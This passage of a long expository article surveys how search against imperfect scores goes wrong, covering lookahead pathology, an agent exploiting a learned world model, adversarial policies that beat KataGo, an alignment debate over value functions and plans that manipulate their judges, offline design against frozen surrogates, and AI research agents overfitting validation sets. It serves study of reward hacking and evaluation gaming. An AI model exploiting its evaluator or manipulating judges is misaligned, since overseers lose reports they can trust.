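| 2 | 14% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 32% | under 0.01% |

When positions are independent, eight levels of search make the program nearly as unreliable as one that rates every position as won, which would be wrong 38% of the time. Minimax picks the option that looks best at every level, so one misjudged position can outweigh several correctly judged ones. When neighbouring positions resemble each other, they provide independent evidence about the same fact, and search combines that evidence. The last column is an extreme case in which no single move could change the result, and real games lie somewhere between that and independent positions.

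Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought several competing explanations together. They examined simulated games as well as two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and identified three factors that matter most:

- the *branching factor*, or number of moves per position, because more moves mean more chances that a bad one looks good;
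- *local similarity*, or how closely the true values of nearby positions agree;
- *granularity*, or how many different scores the evaluation function can give, because a coarse one can't distinguish a slightly better position from a slightly worse one.

The pathology was worst when each position offered many moves, nearby positions had little similarity, and the evaluation function was coarse. It was not widespread in real games, though it could occur in parts of chess and some variants of kalah.

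Chess mostly avoids lookahead pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. A player who is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead after most reasonable moves, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, and chess programs use fine-grained scores. Deeper search also finds some outcomes, such as forced checkmates, that don't have to be estimated by an evaluation function. These protections may be weaker outside two-player games. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes the pathology as a practical problem for programs that look for a route while already moving along it.

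### The same problem in Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo and its successors use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds its search tree one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly picks the move with the highest average result so far, after adding a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it scores that position and includes the score in the averages of all the positions along the way. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) investigates whether this method can also get worse with more search.

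Researchers designed artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, which determines how many of the alternatives to a winning move give up the win. They proved that when every alternative does (a rate of 1), more search can make the method no better than guessing, even if it scores every position perfectly. The proof needs a bonus for rarely tried moves that is so large that the search explores all moves almost equally. For a search of 100 positions, the constant that sets the bonus has to be about 330, while common choices are around 1.

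The failure comes from averaging. Suppose there are two moves in every position and the critical rate is 1. The share of positions won for the player who just moved is 100% right after a good move and 0% right after a bad one. Over the next three levels, the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The difference halves with each level, while the number of positions doubles. A search that explores all moves equally therefore bases its averages mostly on deep positions, where the shares for good and bad moves are almost the same.

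In experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan found the pathology with much smaller bonuses. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, drew the position scores from evaluations by the chess program Stockfish, and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, accuracy fell with more search whatever the other settings. At 0.9, it fell mainly when there were many moves per position and a large bonus, and at 0.5 it hardly ever fell. Minimax search had similar problems at rates of 0.7 and above. The scores were fine-grained, so high granularity alone is not enough to prevent the pathology.

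They also estimated critical rates in real chess, using deep Stockfish searches in place of the true result. The rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled. High critical rates may not cause the pathology in chess programs as they do in the artificial games, where all positions have the same critical rate and the errors in their scores are independent. A chess program that misjudges one position will probably misjudge its neighbours in a similar way. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether Monte Carlo tree search ever behaves like this in a real application, and they recommend that users plot its performance against search effort before relying on it.

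### Agents that exploit a learned world

An agent that can practise inside a world model for a long time has much more opportunity to exploit it. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded random play in a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a world model on the recordings, held it fixed, and trained an agent entirely inside it. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100.

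When the model's predictions contained little randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random (210). It had learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing but did not work on the real ones. Making the model's predictions more random made these tricks unreliable. At the best setting, the agent survived for 918 steps inside the model and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the model became too hard to learn from, and survival time in the real game fell again.

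The experiment is old and used a small model, but it clearly shows the true result collapsing while the score is almost perfect. The agent was trained against the model, though, which allows more exploits than choosing afresh at each step. In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiment, planning with a faulty simulator still improved the average result slightly.

### Errors inside superhuman game players

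A program can also play extremely well with a value function that is wrong in many positions. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. It has a policy, which suggests moves, and a value function, which predicts who will win. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that the two contradict each other in many positions. The value function was also inconsistent and generalised poorly, even where the policy played an optimal strategy. A revised training method reduced the disagreement by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%. An error in a position that neither player would choose to reach doesn't affect ordinary play, and self-play does little to correct it.

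An opponent can exploit such errors. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo running with enough search to play at a superhuman level, even though it loses to human amateurs. It lets KataGo encircle one of its groups, then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones and captures it. KataGo's value function rates the position as an almost certain win for KataGo until shortly before the capture. The method is simple enough that a strong amateur learned it and beat KataGo without a computer's help during the games.

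More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won about seven games in ten when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won most games against each of the three.

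This is mainly what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, because the attacker had trained specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo's own search contributed by choosing the moves that completed the ring, which its value function overrated. But KataGo rarely got into such positions until an opponent steered the game towards them. The attacks therefore prove that a superhuman value function can contain large errors that are hard to remove, but not that a planner will find such errors by itself.

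### Must a value function withstand its own planner?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about what such errors would mean for future agents that make long plans in the real world. Some argue that an agent's value function must be *adversarially robust*, meaning that it gives sensible scores even to inputs chosen to cause errors. Otherwise, they say, the agent's own planner will find inputs that cause them.

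A planner can choose a plan that its value function greatly overrates without any hostile intention, because it looks for plans with a high value. The usual example is an agent that should make diamonds but whose value function also counts an imitation that is much easier to produce. Making imitations then gives a higher value than making real diamonds ever could, so a sufficiently capable planner will make imitations. Developers can correct the errors that the planner finds during training, but a new environment makes other errors reachable, and a better planner reaches more of them. Restricting the planner until it finds no errors may leave the agent too weak to be useful.

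The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts much of this. He argues that an agent that searches all possible plans for the one an evaluation rates highest will find a plan that the evaluation overrates, even if the goal is as simple as planting flowers. There are too many long plans for any evaluation to judge them all correctly, and some would get high ratings by manipulating the people or models that judge them. Turner concludes that developers should not build an agent that aims for a high evaluation, while others conclude that developers need a robust evaluation.

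Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. In one version, the child wants to do whatever she would rate as hard work, and as it gets cleverer, it looks for weaknesses in her judgement. In the other, the child simply wants to work hard. It also judges its plans, and may misjudge some, but it has no reason to look for plans it would misjudge. Turner thinks a capable agent could work in this second way, considering a few plans similar to those that had worked before and choosing what to think about. An agent that wants diamonds, and understands that looking for strange high-scoring plans leads to fewer of them, would not start such a search, so its values would not have to be accurate for every imaginable plan.

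Simple arithmetic supports the part of this argument about optimisation pressure. Suppose one in a million of the plans an agent usually generates is a bad plan that its value function mistakenly scores highly. If the agent considers five plans for each of 1,000 decisions, the chance that such a plan comes up is 0.5%. An exhaustive search finds it every time. The 0.5% figure assumes that the rate stays at one in a million. If the agent learns to generate plans like those its value function has rated highly before, the rate can rise, much as repeated feedback shifted the essays in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

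Critics object, among other things, that Turner's position moves the error without removing it. If developers sometimes reward an agent for pictures of diamonds because they mistake them for real ones, the agent may come to want pictures. It will then pursue them as competently as it would have pursued diamonds, and won't regard this as an exploit. Turner replies that values can be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster. Two people who prefer diamonds of different colours would both make diamonds, whereas a single badly overrated plan can lead to disaster if an agent maximises an evaluation. The critics answer that an error in values can be much larger than a difference in colour preference.

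Another objection is that considering only a few plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe. If the agent is capable, some process must already have selected those plans, and their safety depends on what that process selected for. Critics also think Turner is too pessimistic about evaluations. An evaluation only has to be right about the plans this particular planner can find, not every possible plan, and it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

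The disagreement is therefore largely about what future agents will be like. The argument for robustness is strongest for a system that explicitly searches a wide range of plans with a fixed value function, and Turner agrees that such a system would fail. He describes how a different kind of agent might think and proposes a way to train one, but does not show that the training would produce such an agent. Neither side bases its case on measurements of agents making long plans in the real world.

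### Can enough search correct a value function?

Another reply to concerns about value errors is that search eventually corrects them. In a game with exact rules, Monte Carlo tree search with a standard exploration bonus converges on the best move as it examines more positions. When the search tree reaches the end of the game, final results replace the value function's estimates, and the value function only makes the search faster. Go programs that search this way readily give up territory when they are ahead, because the search counts wins, not margins. A program that had learned to maximize territory would not do this.

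The argument agrees with the bound for an exact model, where the value function's share of the loss shrinks towards zero with longer lookahead. But the search needed can be enormous. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a result that this method's worst-case convergence time grows faster than exponentially with tree depth. KataGo has exact rules and final results, yet it still lost most games against the attacker when searching ten million positions per move.

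The correction also works only if the search reaches true outcomes. If a learned model predicts the outcomes, more search converges on the best plan according to the model, as with the agent that survived almost perfectly among simulated monsters. If a learned score rates the final outcome, as it would for an agent whose developers can't write down what they want, a perfect search returns the plan with the highest score. Such a search removes errors in the estimates made along the way but not errors in the final score, and it is better at finding plans that the score overrates.

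## Improving a design step by step against a frozen predictor

Researchers in engineering, chemistry and biology search over designs much as a planner searches over actions. They might swap an atom in a molecule, change a letter in a DNA sequence or widen a strip of metal on a chip. Measuring each new version may take hours of simulation or weeks of laboratory work, so they often score the changes with a surrogate instead. In *offline model-based optimisation*, they fit the surrogate to past measurements, freeze it, and measure nothing new until the search is over.

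Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the standard method. Researchers have a set of past designs, each a list of numbers x_i with a measured value y_i. They fit a neural network f̂ by making the average of (f̂(x_i) − y_i)² as small as possible. Then they start from a known design and repeatedly apply the update

x_(t+1) = x_t + η · ∇f̂(x_t).

The gradient ∇f̂(x_t) lists how fast the predicted value rises as each number in the design increases, and η sets the size of the step. This method, called *gradient ascent*, needs numbers that can change smoothly, so searches over molecules and proteins often make small random changes instead and keep those that raise the score.

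Each step starts from the previous result, so a few hundred small changes can lead to a design that billions of random proposals would not produce. The limit on how far best-of-N can move from the base policy therefore doesn't apply here.

### One run, from the measured designs outwards

Suppose a design is a single number x with true value 4x − x², which peaks at 4 when x is 2. The past measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the surrogate is the straight line that fits them best, 3x + 1/6. It is off by at most 0.17 within that range. The table shows gradient ascent on the surrogate from x = 0.5 with η = 0.1, so each step adds 0.3 to x.

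| Step | Design x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.57 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.47 | 3.19 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.17 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 10.67 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 12.47 | −0.41 |

The first step stays among the measured designs, where prediction and truth agree. The second step passes the edge of the data, and the prediction is 0.28 too high, but the design still improves. By step 5 the prediction is more than 2 too high, yet the search has found the best possible design. Every later step makes the design worse, because the search follows the predictor's slope, which is still positive after the true slope has turned negative. Stopping at the edge of the data would have prevented this decline, but the design there has a true value of only 3.

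Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, plotted a real run with a similar course. They searched for yeast promoters, stretches of DNA that control when and how strongly a gene is active. A surrogate guided the search, and a second model, trained on more data, scored the results. Both models' scores rose at first. Around iteration 80 the surrogate's score jumped, while the second model's score rose briefly and then fell.

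Real designs have many dimensions, and past designs may hardly differ in some of them. If every measured device has the same thickness, a surrogate of the form a · width + b · thickness + c can fit the data equally well with any b, because c can offset the change. Gradient ascent still changes the thickness, in a direction set by the arbitrary sign of b. Testing the surrogate on measured designs left out of the fitting can't reveal the problem, because they have the same thickness too.

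*HFORD* (2026) describes such a failure in the design of components for millimetre-wave chips. The search brings a design's predicted error close to zero, but a full electromagnetic simulation of that design gives a large error, even though the predictor was accurate on held-out designs. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) points out that an ordinary neural network returns a single number with no estimate of uncertainty, so its output gives no warning of such a failure.

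### Checking molecules with a second model

An easy check is to score the designs with another model that did not guide the search. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz and colleagues, 2019) points out failures that the usual performance measures miss. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes Renz and colleagues' test in detail and repeats it.

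Renz and colleagues took three sets of molecules with known activity against a protein and split each set in half. They trained a guide model on one half, a first control model on the same half with a different random seed, and a second control model on the other half. Each model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classed a molecule as active. They then used three search methods to find molecules that the guide scored highly. The guide's scores rose, but both control scores ended well below the guide's and sometimes fell during the search. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches had exploited quirks of one particular model or its data.

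Langevin and colleagues checked whether the models agreed before any search. They held out a tenth of the molecules, added close chemical variants, and scored them with all three models. The molecules that the guide rated highest scored about 0.3 lower on average with the control trained on the other half. On one of the sets, the best held-out molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the guide but below 0.2 with that control. This is the optimizer's curse again, and large errors were likely because each set had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active.

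Langevin and colleagues then calculated the range of control scores to expect from ordinary molecules with the same guide scores. The control scores in the searches never fell below the 95% range. They conclude that the original disagreement explains the gap, but elsewhere they say only that they cannot rule this explanation out. Their evidence supports the weaker claim, because the range describes individual molecules, while the control scores they compared with it were averages. An average can be far too low and still lie inside such a range. The gap is also harder to explain this way for the control trained on the same half as the guide, because that control's disagreement with the guide did not grow with the score on held-out molecules.

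A further test used two tasks in which the three models agreed on held-out molecules. One task divided pairs of similar molecules between the halves, and the other used larger forests that were less sensitive to single molecules. The control scores now stayed close to the guide's scores. However, the searches also began from molecules in the held-out data instead of the earlier random ones from a large database. Starting near the data may itself have prevented some of the exploitation, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of agreement between the models.

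Control models also can't detect errors they share with the guide. In the repaired tasks, one search method still produced molecules unsuitable as drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three models scored its molecules highly.

### Docking scores and greasy molecules

More data would not correct a score that leaves out part of the goal. Docking programs, for example, estimate how well a molecule fits into a pocket of a protein. The score usually comes from a fixed calculation rather than a fitted network, so there is no training data for the designs to move away from. But it still tends to favour large, greasy molecules, which stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly in water.

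In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) trained a molecule generator to optimise only the docking score for a bacterial protein. Its best molecules were heavy, greasy and unlike typical drugs. The paper also cites results for GraphGA, a genetic algorithm that isn't trained on the score and only mutates and recombines high-scoring molecules. After 400,000 docking calculations, GraphGA's top 500 molecules averaged 521 daltons in weight and 0.32 in drug-likeness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that plans chemical syntheses found no way to make any of the top 100.

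Adding the missing goals to the score helped. When Guo and Schwaller rewarded docking and the existence of a synthesis route, average drug-likeness was between 0.36 and 0.52, depending on the settings. When they also rewarded drug-likeness and simple structure, it rose to between 0.67 and 0.79, and average weight fell to about 370 to 380 daltons. But with the same 1,000 calculations, the search found fewer clearly different molecules with very good docking scores, which predict strong binding. It found 4 to 7 on average, compared with 24 to 49 under the two-part score. None of these figures comes from a laboratory, so whether the molecules bind is unknown.

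### Proteins that convinced the predictor but not the bacteria

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, tested their designs in a laboratory. They wanted proteins whose copies join into symmetric rings. Their search started from a random sequence of amino acids and made random changes guided by AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's structure and gives a confidence score for the prediction. The search raised a combined score for confidence and symmetry, usually over a few hundred steps.

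Wicky and colleagues chose 150 high-confidence designs and had bacteria produce them. Almost none dissolved properly, and none of the few that partly dissolved had both the expected number of copies and the expected structure. They suspected that the search had found sequences that AlphaFold2 rated highly despite their unrealistic physical properties.

To test this, the researchers kept the predicted backbones (the three-dimensional paths of the protein chains) and discarded the sequences. A second network, ProteinMPNN, generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone, and AlphaFold2 predicted which would fold as intended.

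| Laboratory result | Sequences from the search | New sequences for the backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Produced in large amounts in soluble form | almost none | 71 |
| Median soluble yield per litre of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Size consistent with the design | not reported | 50 |

(*Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the same experiments but reports 73 soluble designs instead of 71.) Seven of the new proteins formed crystals good enough to reveal their structures, and all seven closely matched the designs. The search had therefore found usable backbones but poor sequences. Hundreds of search steps against AlphaFold2's confidence had produced sequences that failed, but that confidence was still useful for filtering a few dozen sequences generated by another model.

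Checking the sequences with a control model would have caught most of these failures before the laboratory work. RoseTTAFold2, another structure predictor, gave low-confidence predictions for most of the original sequences but predicted the intended structure for almost all the new ones. It differed from the guide in more than its random seed or sample of data, unlike the control models in the molecule tests.

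Maximising a predictor's confidence doesn't always fail this badly. In earlier work with a different predictor, trRosetta, 62 of 129 designed proteins were soluble and had the expected structural elements, according to the review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*.

### A case where gradient ascent held up

Yang and colleagues expected plain gradient ascent to fail on enhancers, stretches of human DNA that boost gene activity. They trained surrogates only on weaker sequences, for instance those below the 60th percentile of measured activity. To make gradients usable, they let each position hold a mixture of the four DNA letters, then converted the mixtures back into ordinary sequences. They scored the results with a judge model trained on the full dataset.

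With the 60th-percentile surrogates, gradient ascent ranked first of six methods in liver cells, fifth in blood cells and last in nerve cells, by the average judged score of its best 16 sequences. Those averages were 0.59, 0.52 and 0.48, all above the 90th percentile of measured sequences, which is about 0.45, so the surrogates had led to better sequences than any in their training data. In some of the blood-cell runs, though, the judge's score rose sharply and then dropped while the surrogate's score kept rising.

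The judge was also a learned model, and its training data included the sequences used to train the surrogate. An error both models had learned would raise both scores, and nobody measured the new sequences in cells. The experiment therefore shows that gains against one model carried over to another trained on more data, which didn't happen in the tests by Renz and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues don't know why gradient ascent did so well, but suggest that the data may be responsible. One possible reason is that enhancer activity depends largely on short sites where proteins attach to the DNA. A simple model that only counted these sites had a correlation of about 0.65 with measured activity. If each additional site adds a similar amount, a trend learned from weak sequences still holds in strong ones. In the straight-line example, the true slope would then never turn negative.

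### Scoring unfamiliar designs low

A *conservative surrogate* gives low scores to designs unlike those in its data. Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed a widely used version in 2021. During training, they repeatedly run a few steps of gradient ascent on the unfinished surrogate to find designs that it may overrate. They then minimise

average of (f̂(x_i) − y_i)² + α · (average f̂ of the found designs − average f̂ of the measured designs).

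The first term keeps predictions accurate on the data. The second lowers the scores of the designs that a search would reach, and α sets how strongly. After training, the score falls when a search leaves the data, so the search is less likely to continue in that direction.

The penalty applies to unfamiliar designs whether they are good or bad. In the straight-line example, a conservative surrogate that peaked at the edge of the data would stop the search at a true value of 3. That is better than the 1.75 reached after ten steps without the penalty, but worse than the 4 available outside the data. Past measurements contain no designs from that region, so they can't show how large α should be.

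For regulatory DNA, the benefit of the penalty is unclear. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier project combined gradient ascent with conservative training but never tested gradient ascent alone. Their own results suggest that plain gradient ascent might have done fairly well there too.

Another approach is to reward only sufficiently confident predictions. In *Confidence is the key*, van Weesep, Chankeshwara and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to design peptides, short chains of amino acids, that can pass through cell membranes. With an ordinary predictor as the reward, the average predicted probability of success rose from 0.51 to 0.87, but far fewer of the peptides met a stricter test of confidence. When the reward favoured passing that test, about half of the peptides passed after 150 training steps. But the test's guarantee assumes that new peptides come from the same distribution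 as its calibration data, and the search is designed to move away from that distribution. Without laboratory measurements, the higher pass rate is therefore weak evidence that more of the peptides can cross membranes.

### Retraining the surrogate during the search

If researchers can take new measurements during the search, they can test a surrogate outside its original data instead of guessing how it behaves there. In the straight-line example, a line fitted to designs spread evenly between a and b has slope 4 − (a + b). Once designs between 1.5 and 2.5 have been measured, a line fitted to those has slope zero, and the search stops at the best design. New measurements also change which designs are worth trying. Kim and colleagues note that offline methods usually avoid uncertain regions, while methods that can take measurements along the way explore them to learn more.

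Obeed and Jian measured how often a surrogate's gradient points the right way in *Learning While Searching* (November 2026). Their method searches for a device with a requested response, such as a particular frequency curve. A network proposes a design, a simulator calculates its true response, and they adjust the surrogate to fit that one result. They also periodically retrain it on every design simulated so far. Because their test simulators were mathematical formulas, they could compare the surrogate's gradient with the true one. The table gives the share of checks in which a small step along the surrogate's gradient would have reduced the true error.

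| How the surrogate learns during the search | Resonance problem | Filter-like problem |
|---|---|---|
| From each new design, with regular retraining on all data | 92% | 79% |
| Regular retraining on all data only | 90% | 77% |
| From each new design only | 47% | 47% |

Without retraining on all the data, the gradient was no better than a random direction, which would be right about half the time. Obeed and Jian explain that adjusting the surrogate to one design corrects its value there but not its slope. This surrogate still changed after every simulation, so the 47% does not describe a frozen one. A frozen surrogate's gradient could be more accurate near its training data and less accurate far from it.

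After 2,800 simulations per target, the final error on the resonance problem was 442 times as large without the regular retraining as with it. On the filter-like problem it was only 2.1 times as large, partly because much of the improvement there came from random changes to the best design so far.

Obeed and Jian also designed a real millimetre-wave filter with a commercial simulator. Their method needed about 1,200 simulations, while an earlier project used 16,300 to build a dataset in advance and search a surrogate fitted to it. At five minutes each, that is about four days of simulation instead of 57. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method because its target was the response of the earlier project's finished design, which was known to be achievable. When Obeed and Jian instead set numerical limits with no known solution, the method's best design after 1,620 simulations only partly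 met them.

### When past data cannot be enough

Fitting a more accurate surrogate to a fixed dataset doesn't always make up for the lack of new measurements. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) collects several proofs by Eric Balkanski, Yaron Singer and colleagues. The proofs concern problems where a learner can predict the value of almost all designs from a moderate number of examples, and where an algorithm that can choose which designs to measure quickly finds a good one. Yet no algorithm can find a good design for these problems from a moderate number of past examples alone.

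One such problem is to minimize a bowl-shaped (convex) function with values between 0 and 1. No method limited to past examples can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, whatever distribution the examples come from, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In these constructions, the best designs depend on a hidden grouping of the design's parts. Typical examples reveal most of the grouping but not the part that determines the best design. A surrogate can therefore pass any test on typical designs and still lack the information needed to find the best ones. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't establish how often real molecules or devices resemble them.

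Qian and colleagues also prove that for some standard problems and search methods, including gradient descent on convex functions, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate at the designs the search visits. For gradient methods, its slopes must be accurate there as well as its values. This is hard to check in advance because the surrogate's errors affect where the search goes. Researchers can collect data along that path if they measure designs during the search, but with a frozen surrogate they have to rely on past data, which may not cover it.

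## Reusing one fixed evaluation through a long run of experiments

An AI research agent is a language model that runs experiments on its own. It edits the code that trains a model, runs the training, tests the trained model on examples kept out of the training data, and decides what to try next. These examples are the *validation set*, and an agent may use the same set hundreds of times. In the simplest version of this loop, often called autoresearch, the agent keeps a change if the validation score improves and undoes it otherwise. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, allowing 100 experiments per run. The keep-or-undo agent improved results on new test data almost as much as the best of the more elaborate searches did (0.192 against 0.193 on the paper's scale).

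The validation score is an average over a finite sample, not a learned score. It is relevant here because researchers have measured long runs of experiments guided by one fixed score of this kind.

A surrogate can be badly wrong about a design unlike its training data. A validation score is not fitted to training data, so it measures an unusual model as accurately as a familiar one, provided that the examples are a fair sample of the cases the user cares about. If a model is right half the time, its measured accuracy on 5,000 examples has a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points. Even these small errors are a danger, because the agent's later choices depend on them.

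### How repeated use can wear out a sample

Suppose coin flips decided the right answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions, so no model can be right more than half the time on new questions. An agent submits 500 sets of random answers and sees each score. The best set scores about 52.1% by luck, which is the optimizer's curse again. The agent can score higher by flipping every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answering each question by a majority vote of all the sets. Each set is now right slightly more than half the time on this sample, and these small advantages add up. The combined answers score about 60%, though they are still right only half the time on new questions.

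This reuse is *adaptive*: later submissions depend on earlier scores. With k submissions and n examples, picking the best submission inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(log k / n), while the vote inflates it roughly in proportion to √(k/n). Research agents don't normally search this way, but the example proves that a fixed sample offers no general protection against a long adaptive search.

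*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a standard argument, counting the models the search could have produced, to show when reusing an evaluation is safe.

1. Take one model chosen without using the validation set. If each example contributes an error between 0 and 1, the chance that the measured average is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
2. Suppose the search can only end in one of M models, and the validation set played no part in drawing up that list. The chance that any model on the list is off by more than ε is at most M times as large.
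3. Setting that chance equal to δ gives a margin that holds for the whole list with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε = √( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

With 5,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.9 points for a single model and 4.2 points for a list of a million. The margin depends on the logarithm of M, the number of models in the list, and this logarithm is the length of the description needed to pick one model from the list. A search therefore can't overfit much if its result has a short description, however many experiments it took.

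When an agent sees exact scores, the number of models it could produce is very large. Accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 values, so 49 scores can form 5,001^49 different histories, and each could lead to a different 50th model. The margin of error that covers all of these models is more than 20 percentage points. This is only an upper limit on the error, but it guarantees very little.

### Telling the agent only whether it improved

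The *ladder* shortens the list by giving the agent less information. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed it in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. Their version reported a rounded score that changed only when a new model beat the best so far. Bertran and colleagues reduce the answer to one bit, so the agent learns only whether its model beat the previous best.

The agent still adapts, but the counting argument applies. For given training data and given random choices by the agent, the same sequence of yes and no answers always leads to the same models. The first model always counts as an improvement. The model at the j-th improvement then depends only on when the other j − 1 improvements came, so with 50 submissions there are at most "49 choose j − 1" possibilities. Bertran and colleagues allow up to seven improvements and divide a 5% chance of error equally among them. With 5,000 examples,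 the formula gives these margins:

| Improvement | Possible models | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | about 14 million | 4.7 points |

If the researchers set the limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements before the run, the probability that all seven margins hold is at least 95%. In the coin-flip example, 500 random submissions would beat the previous best only about seven times. The agent would learn little about the other 493 and couldn't tell which of them to reverse.

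These margins limit how far the current best model's score can be from its true value. They don't guarantee that each accepted change was a real improvement, because a model can beat the previous best by less than the margin. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present a stricter method called REUSE that does guarantee this, with a chance of error the user chooses. It compares each candidate with the current system on the same tasks and reports to the agent only which candidate it accepted, if any. It also divides the allowed chance of error among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to the current round.

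A longer run has more possible histories, so REUSE needs stronger evidence. Suppose there are 10,000 evaluation tasks, eight candidates per round and a 5% chance of error, and a candidate's results differ from the current system's on a tenth of the tasks. By Sun and colleagues' formula, REUSE can reliably detect a gain of about 1.2 points in the first round. In round 200, after five accepted changes, the gain has to be about 3.2 points. They prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for a class of similar rules.

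REUSE was tested in runs of 200 rounds, in which a language model with 7 billion parameters proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. With the acceptance rules of existing systems and other statistical methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement, compared with none with REUSE. Yet REUSE's final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. Its main benefit in this experiment was identifying which improvements were real, since a simpler rule could accept some useless changes and still produce about as good a program.

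Other researchers leave the search unrestricted and check its result afterwards. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) freezes the selected models after the search and evaluates them once on held-out data. This gives an unbiased final estimate, but errors in the validation score can still misdirect the search.

### A 72-hour search with and without a fixed evaluation

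Earlier research agents often stopped improving, or got worse, when they ran for longer. Their developers attributed this to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation with a new agent from Meta. The agent worked on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. The paper reports the agent's average percentile rank, roughly the percentage of entries it would have beaten.

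In one version, the agents chose their own validation examples and reported their own scores. In the other, the system divided the labelled data once. The agents trained on 80% of it, scores on a hidden 10% guided the search, and scores on another hidden 10% determined which model to submit. The system computed every score itself and never showed the agents the hidden labels.

| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
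|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and reported by the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden and the same for all models | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The standard errors are about four points, so the first row shows a stall between 24 and 72 hours rather than a clear fall. With the hidden evaluation, the rank was 15 points higher after 24 hours and almost 20 points higher after 72.

A fixed evaluation can help because its errors largely cancel when the system compares two models. Suppose one model is right 81% of the time and another 80%. If each is tested on its own random set of 1,000 examples, the better model scores higher only 71% of the time, because the other may get an easier set. If both are tested on the same set, and exactly one of them is right on 5% of the examples, the better model scores higher 92% of the time. When every model has its own test set, a long search also has more chances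 to give a poor model an easy one. The search may then treat that model as the best so far and build on it.

The code that computes a self-reported score can also contain bugs. In one competition, an agent's program compared labels stored as text with labels stored as numbers, so its measured error was zero whatever it predicted. A search that always keeps the best-scoring program would keep that one forever.

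Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier declines, not memorisation of the validation data. To check this, they chose final models in two ways, by the score that had guided the search and by the score on the untouched 10%. Models chosen by the guiding score kept improving on the test data as the run went on, whereas they should have got worse if the search had overfitted the examples that guided it. The two methods also gave almost the same results. Choosing by the test results, which no real user could do, would have raised the rank by only about four points.

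This is good evidence that agents didn't overfit the hidden set during 72 hours of search. It is weaker evidence about why the earlier agents' performance declined, because the new protocol hid the validation labels those agents could see and, at the same time, changed who computed the score and whether the examples stayed the same. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that real overfitting may appear when agents have more computing power.

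### Fitting a strategy into 32 tokens

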